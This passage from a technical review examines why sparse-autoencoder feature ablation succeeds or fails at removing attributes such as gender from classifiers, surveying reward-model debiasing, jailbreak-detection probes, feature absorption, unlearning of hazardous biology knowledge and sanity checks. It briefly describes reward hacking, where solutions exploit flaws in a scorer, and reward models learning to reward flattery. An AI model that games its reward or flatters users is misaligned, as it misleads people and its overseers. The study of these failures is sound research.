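The similarity of the professions matters too. Suppose the hints about gender left after deletion are weak, doubling the odds of one profession over another for a man and halving them for a woman. If the rest of a biography favours professor over nurse by 50 to 1, the odds become 100 to 1 for a man and 25 to 1 for a woman, and the classifier chooses professor for both. If the rest favours surgeon over physician by only 1.5 to 1, the odds become 3 to 1 for a man and 0.75 to 1 for a woman, so the classifier chooses surgeon for the man and physician for the woman. The full dataset contains many such close pairs,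 so hints that were harmless with two professions can change the prediction.

The training method may add to the difference. The replication fitted only a linear probe, whereas Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which could learn to infer gender by combining scattered cues. The two-profession task is harder in one respect, because gender and profession coincide perfectly in its training data, but this matters less when the vocabulary already separates the professions so well.

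### What a better test requires

Dictionary features would have a clear advantage on an attribute that no word list captures and that nobody has named in advance. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, meets the first condition. "Yes, that's right" is sycophantic only when the user is wrong, so a word list can't distinguish sycophantic replies from good ones. A feature in a later layer could, because its activation can depend on the user's question as well as the reply.

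Marks suggested the Amazon review task, which uses product reviews labelled by sentiment and product category, as a more suitable comparison than the biographies. Many words reveal what a product is, so a deletion list would have to be much longer than one for pronouns. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, already includes these reviews, but it chooses features with a probe trained on labels for the unwanted attribute, partly to avoid the cost and possible biases of a language-model judge. When those labels are available, feature ablation should be compared with LEACE and balanced retraining as well as word deletion.

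In a test of whether the features reveal the attribute, the person reading them must not know what it is. A second person should spend the same amount of time on the training texts, or on the words that a simple classifier weights most heavily. If both people find the attribute, the dictionary wasn't needed to find it. The researchers should also choose the layer, the number of features and the deletion list before anyone looks at the balanced test data, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

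The missing examples should be hard to obtain for a real reason, since otherwise a developer would do better to collect them. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, also by Marks, gives a medical example in which all the chest X-rays with pneumonia come from one hospital and all those without it come from another, so the classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Fixing the data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. An X-ray also isn't text from which a word can be deleted, though if the hospital's name were printed on it, masking the name would be a similar shortcut.

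These requirements also make the test harder for SHIFT, because an attribute that no word list can capture may also lack features that a person can interpret. A convincing result would need an attribute that depends on context but still produces interpretable features.

### Attempts with reward models

Reward models are a natural place to look for such a result. They score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, so if people tend to prefer longer or more flattering answers, the model can learn to reward length or flattery. In 2025 the replication proposed ablating irrelevant features in reward models, and its authors knew of no research that separated concepts such as sycophancy and correctness. Several later papers have applied sparse autoencoders or similar networks to reward models,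 though under different conditions from SHIFT.

*SteerRM* (2026) describes a procedure that doesn't train the reward model further. It generates pairs of answers that differ in surface format or style, uses them to identify features related to format in a sparse autoencoder, and suppresses those features when the model scores an answer. Someone therefore has to name the attribute first. For format, the obvious equivalent of word deletion is to strip the headings and bullet points from both answers before scoring them.

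*BiasReducer* (2026) uses more supervision. It trains a network like a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the difference between the reward model's representations of a preferred and a rejected answer. Sparse reconstruction doesn't determine which coordinate represents which attribute, so the training ties selected coordinates to length, sycophancy and confidence. For length, one coordinate tracks the natural length differences between answers, and rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer set its direction. An extra term captures changes common to all the rewrites, so that they don't count as length. The method covers an attribute that word lists miss, but it can't discover such an attribute on its own.

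*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) comes closer to discovery. It selects features in process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, by comparing normal samples with cases of reward hacking, where a solution exploits flaws in the scoring. A t-statistic measures how far a feature's average activation differs between the two sets, relative to the variation within them. Someone has to identify cases where the model went wrong, but doesn't have to say in advance what it wrongly rewards. Misclassified male nurses would be the equivalent cases, but the ambiguous set contains no male nurses. In one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, about 3,600 features were active on average at the end of training, so a person would need the statistic to narrow them down before reading any.

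A fair test would also include methods that use no dictionary. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate information that should determine the reward from information that shouldn't. On mathematical problems, the model's average reward hardly changed with answer length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). This figure should be read alongside a measure of accuracy, because a model that gave every answer the same reward would have a standard deviation of zero.

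Shan and Mueller conclude from their ablations in Gemma-2-9B that demographic bias comes from mechanisms specific to each task rather than from general markers of gender or race. If so, a list of gendered words would miss part of the problem. But looking beyond word lists doesn't guarantee an improvement. For education, ablation reduced the bias when they chose the features by correlation and increased it when they chose them by attribution.

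## Finding out why feature ablation failed

Feature ablation can fail even if the person reading the features judges every one correctly. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods, or barely better than dictionaries with random parts. Most of these groups tested how well features detect a concept, or whether changing features makes a language model forget a subject, rather than trying to remove an attribute. But their results suggest causes that a developer can check for when an ablation fails.

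The accuracies on the four groups help narrow down the cause. If male professors and female nurses score 95 per cent and the other two groups score 60, the classifier still relies on gender. If all four groups score 70, it no longer favours either gender but has lost much of the information about profession. If professors of both genders score 98 and nurses of both genders score 50, the threshold is probably in the wrong place, and refitting can correct it.

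A developer with enough labelled examples from every group should also fit a new last layer to the unedited vectors. If the new layer also does badly, the failure is probably due to information missing from the representation, rather than to the ablation.

### A competitor with labels

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. One reason was an experiment on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to make a chatbot ignore its rules. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Such test data is out of distribution, meaning that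 it differs systematically from the training data.

Smith and colleagues expected dictionary features to help because a probe limited to a few interpretable features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that can use the whole vector. But an ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes on single features could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was clearly worse out of distribution. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

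One commenter pointed out that the linear probe is in some sense the best possible tool for this task, because it can search every direction for the one that fits the labels, whereas the dictionary's directions were fixed before anyone chose the concept. A probe on a few dictionary features also cannot use anything the dictionary failed to capture.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those features. To see what a practitioner would gain from these feature probes, they picked whichever of five ordinary methods had the best validation score and recorded its test score, then repeated the selection with the probes included.

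With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked a feature probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder, since a probe on the whole vector should overfit more easily when data are poor. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding feature probes did not raise the average score at any setting. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, a feature probe did no better on average than logistic regression on the whole vector. On eight tasks with out-of-distribution test data, logistic regression generalised better.

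Kantamneni and colleagues found that feature probes using only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 per cent of tasks. Feature probes using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text did so on 19.6 per cent. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, which reduced the figure to 8.7 per cent.

All these tasks had labels for the concept being detected, but the ambiguous set has no labels that separate gender from profession, so a gender probe trained on it could learn profession instead. These results don't show that a supervised method would beat SHIFT under SHIFT's conditions, but they support using good labels directly when they exist. A method that detects a concept well may also not remove it well, since INLP showed that removing the direction that best predicts gender can leave gender readable.

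One of Kantamneni and colleagues' smaller experiments is closer to SHIFT. On three of the out-of-distribution tasks, they had a language model rank the eight most predictive features by relevance, using descriptions of the features. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For the third, recognising politicians, they report an increase of 0.077 but conclude that the task needs all eight features, so the AUC presumably fell.

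These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in data, and one feature shows why. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French because the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" would therefore have been too broad. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent women might respond only to English pronouns, and ablating it would leave other signs of gender untouched. A developer can check for this by running the chosen features on paraphrases, translations and biographies that mention gender in other ways.

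Both groups did find features useful for noticing faults in data. Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmless from harmful prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

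They then found the same fault without a dictionary, by running the logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. The success of this simple method weakens the argument that dictionary features are needed to discover an unknown attribute. The same test might well show that the faulty profession classifier is most active on gendered pronouns.

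In a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels say that existing tools for browsing features made the faults considerably easier to find. They add that the simple method ranks tokens by the probe's total score, so it might miss a pattern that is only the second or third most important to the probe, whereas a dictionary lists several features separately.

### Whether the tests are about sparse autoencoders

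Researchers disagreed about which hopes for sparse autoencoders such results count against. In an exchange on the social network X that Marks copied into the comments on the DeepMind report, Neel Nanda, an author of both studies, listed three hopes: finding concepts nobody had anticipated, representing each concept crisply, and decomposing a model's activations completely. He considered the probing experiment a test of the last two. Tom McGrath, another researcher, was mainly interested in the first, because he thinks people can learn something really new only from unsupervised methods.

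Marks replied that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better. Classifiers would also have to generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This assumption is about classification and has little to do with how anyone finds the concepts. If it is wrong, the experiment shows a limit of interpretability in general, on a task where Marks saw no strong reason to expect interpretability to help. He thought a fair test would let a person use their understanding to allow or exclude features, as in SHIFT.

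Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because of many results, including failed attempts at other tasks and known faults in the dictionaries. He also thought such a large gap counted against sparse autoencoders whatever the reason. Either harmful intent is not a real concept in the model, or the dictionaries failed to find it.

Marks's objection is convincing for probes limited to a few features. But Smith and colleagues also tested a linear probe that could use the dictionary's whole reconstruction of each vector, and the objection does not apply to that test. This probe scored about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original vectors on prompts like the training data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. The dictionary had therefore discarded relevant information, which a test on prompts like the training data would hardly have shown.

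Marks cares more about removing known attributes than about discovering unknown ones, and later estimated that finding unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value. Another commenter suspected that data isolating the unwanted behaviour would usually be available if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpreting models. This seems right for biographies, since male nurses are easy to find, but less so for patients, since someone would have to move them between hospitals.

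The negative results are also less independent than they look, because the studies share researchers. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on the DeepMind report and on the unlearning study below. But these researchers are unlikely to be biased against sparse autoencoders, since they had put a lot of work into them, and Kantamneni and Engels write that they wanted the method to succeed.

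### An attribute hidden in other features

Ablation also fails if the attribute is present in features that the person did not select. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied two ways this happens, using the first letter of a word as a property that is easy to verify.

One possible cause of failure is feature splitting, in which a broad feature is divided into narrower ones. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that this happened in larger dictionaries. One dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the person doing the ablation finds all the narrower features.

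In absorption, which is harder to notice, a feature appears to represent a general concept but stays inactive on some examples of it, because a more specific feature has incorporated the general one's direction. The penalty on activations encourages this whenever one concept implies another.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction for "female" and $\mathbf{m}$ the direction for "midwife", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Suppose all the midwives in the dictionary's training text are women. A midwife's vector is then $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{m}$, and any other woman's is $\mathbf{g}$. The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction. On a midwife both have an activation of 1, which makes a total of 2. Another dictionary has the features

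$$f_{\text{woman}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{x}), \qquad f_{\text{midwife}}=\sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

with decoder directions $\mathbf{g}$ and $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{m})/\sqrt{2}$. On a midwife, the "woman" feature is now zero and the "midwife" feature is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every training vector perfectly, but this one has less total activation, so training prefers it.

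The table shows what ablation does with this second dictionary. The table includes a male midwife, whose vector is $\mathbf{m}$, although the dictionary's training text contained no male midwives.

| Person | Original vector | "Woman" ablated | Both features ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a midwife | $\mathbf{g}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ |
| Man, not a midwife | $\mathbf{0}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ |
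| Female midwife | $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{m}$ | $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{m}$ | $\mathbf{0}$ |
| Male midwife | $\mathbf{m}$ | $\mathbf{m}$ | $-\mathbf{g}$ |

Ablating "woman" hides gender for everyone except the midwives, whom it doesn't affect. A person choosing which features to ablate would probably keep "midwife", because midwifery is relevant to recognising nurses. Ablating "midwife" as well removes the information about midwifery and still leaves the male midwife distinguishable, because it subtracts a female component that he never had.

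Chanin and colleagues found a real case of this in Gemma-2-2B. One feature detected words starting with "s" well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found). But it was inactive on the word "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction a linear probe used for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the signal.

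Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. But when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from that feature before switching it off, there was no significant effect. The model had therefore been getting the first letter from the absorbed component.

They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and found more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which a single absorbing feature dominates. First letters may be unusually prone to absorption, because every word has one and a dictionary often has features for particular words. But some words also imply a gender, so a gender feature could be absorbed in the same way. The mechanism applies more directly to removing an attribute than the probing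 results do. It explains how a feature can look right in every example a person reads and still miss some of the people it should cover.

To test for splitting, a developer can rank the features by their association with gender and ablate progressively more of them. If a new probe's accuracy at predicting gender keeps falling, the earlier ablations missed some of the parts. Chanin and colleagues count a split when adding one more feature to a probe raises its F1 score by more than 0.03.

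To test for absorption, the developer looks for biographies in which all the chosen features are inactive but a linear probe still predicts gender correctly. If a feature is among the most active in these biographies and its decoder direction points partly along the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed gender information. The developer can remove only the component along the probe's direction and keep the rest of the feature. But this requires a good estimate of the gender direction, and a developer who has one could erase that direction from the whole vector instead.

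If gender stays readable however many features the developer ablates, it may be encoded in the reconstruction error $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$, which ablation leaves unchanged. Even a small error can reveal gender, because a probe can give a faint signal more weight. The developer can test this by training a gender probe on the error alone, within one profession. If the probe succeeds, ablating features cannot remove all the gender information, whichever features the developer selects. Using the reconstruction without the error would remove that signal, but also any task information in the error.

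### Edits that are too weak or too blunt

Sometimes the selected features are relevant, but setting them to zero changes little. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two small Gemma models. They started with a standard set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. This left 172 questions for the first-generation Gemma 2B.

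In a case study, researchers tested the effect of one feature for evolution and natural selection on the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Whenever the feature was active, they replaced its activation with a fixed value. At zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99, and at −5 little had changed. The probability fell between about −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model was almost certain of a wrong answer. For comparison, the feature's highest natural activation on the biology questions was 10.88. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not drop until the value went below −30.

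Farrell and colleagues conclude that setting features to zero is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. Zeroing probably fails because the model has several sources for an answer and can still produce it when one is missing. SHIFT also sets features to zero, but it removes 55 of them at many points in the model. The failure with one feature on one question is therefore only weak evidence against SHIFT, since it more likely shows that too little was removed.

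A developer should not copy the negative values used in unlearning, because removing an attribute requires the model to treat two groups of people alike, not to fail at something. Suppose a feature for "she" has an activation of 3 for women and 0 for men. Setting it to zero makes them equal. Replacing it with −20 whenever it is active gives women −20 and men 0, which makes gender easier for a refitted classifier to detect and could lead it to use gender. If zeroing is too weak, the developer should look for more features or ablate at more points in the model.

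Stronger edits also had side effects. On Gemma-2-2B, Farrell and colleagues chose features that were often active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and changed 10, 20 or 50 of them at once. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on the unwanted subject and preserve them elsewhere. At similar levels of forgetting, changing the features damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, although it apparently damaged the prediction of ordinary text less.

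RMU also has faults. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option "A" for 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent, so some of the apparent forgetting may be disruption rather than lost knowledge. Farrell and colleagues also cite evidence that removing a single direction from the activations restores much of the forgotten knowledge.

To test whether their own method merely disrupted the model, they used the same features to decide when to intervene but changed a randomly chosen feature instead. This produced much less forgetting on Gemma-2-2B, so the specific directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, the random change worked as well as the original method, so any large disturbance may have been enough there. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) claims success with a related method, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continues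 this line of research.

For a profession classifier, the earlier test of swapping pronouns and names also shows whether the edit is too weak. To check whether the edit removes too much, the developer can refit the last layer on labelled examples from all four groups. If accuracy recovers, the information about profession is still there and the old weights caused the drop. If it does not, the ablation has probably removed information the task needs, as Bărbălau and colleagues found for hair colour and as LEACE does when attribute and task are correlated. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen features of similar strength shows how much of the damage any edit of that size would cause.

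### Dictionaries that miss the model's features

All the repairs so far assume that the dictionary contains roughly the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this data, each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active at a time.

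In the more realistic version, some directions occurred in about 6 per cent of the data points and others in only about three in a million. All four types explained 71 per cent of the variance, which researchers would usually consider fairly good. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and almost all of those directions were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others recovered almost none.

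If real dictionaries behave similarly, they will contain features for common attributes more often than for rare ones. Gender is common in text, which may be one reason SHIFT worked on the biographies. The marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on an X-ray might have no feature. However, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike those in a real model, and nobody knows how many directions a real model uses.

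On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three partly random kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can change them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. A frozen encoder keeps its random initial rules for when each feature responds, except for the threshold, which is trained. The table gives results for one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B. Probing means classifying texts with the single most predictive feature. Editing means changing one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

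| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Features from the soft-frozen dictionary were also almost as easy to interpret as those from the fully trained one. A language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. Its predictions were right 88 per cent of the time for the soft-frozen dictionary and 90 per cent for the fully trained one.

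Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say in their summary that the baselines match trained dictionaries, because they take the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder came close in probing but was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all their models and dictionary types, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

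The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, and could learn a good deal about the model. A direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its original direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the original. In Chanin and colleagues' example, a similarity of 0.12 was enough to carry a word's first letter. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, but that minimum still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a direction at right angles.

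They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. For feature ablation, the main lesson is that readable features are not enough to show that a dictionary has found what the model uses. None of the experiments removed an attribute from a classifier. The editing experiment comes closest, but it learns which features to change from training data, whereas in SHIFT a person chooses them.

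A developer can apply the same check to an ablation by training the three baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the real dictionary, then selecting features, ablating them and refitting in the same way. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on a single processor, so the check is practical for a small model. If a baseline gives the same worst-group accuracy over several random seeds, the learned features did not cause the improvement. There is some indirect evidence that the learned features did cause the improvement in SHIFT, since ablating neurons worked much worse even with gender labels, but a model has far fewer neurons than a dictionary has features.

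### From symptom to cause

Several causes can be present at once, and most of the tests need at least a few attribute labels.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised method does better | It had labels for the attribute | Give both methods the same labels, including those for tuning |
| A new last layer on balanced data also does badly | The representation lacks task information, or there are too few examples | Add examples, then try another layer or model |
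| Gender becomes less predictable with every further ablation | Feature splitting | Keep adding features until a gender probe stops getting worse |
| The classifier follows gender only for certain kinds of people | Absorption | Find people for whom the chosen features are inactive but a gender probe is right |
| Gender stays predictable however many features are off | Reconstruction error or missing features | Train a gender probe on the reconstruction error alone |
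| The repair fails on new wording or another language | Features narrower than their descriptions | Run the chosen features on paraphrases and translations |
| Predictions barely change after ablation | An edit that is too weak | Swap names and pronouns and see whether predictions change |
| Accuracy falls in all four groups | An edit that is too blunt, or a last layer that no longer fits | Refit on balanced examples and compare with random ablations |
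| The features are readable but ablating them doesn't help | A dictionary that misses the model's features | Repeat the ablation with partly random dictionaries |
| Deleting words works equally well | A task that is too easy | Use an attribute that no word list captures |
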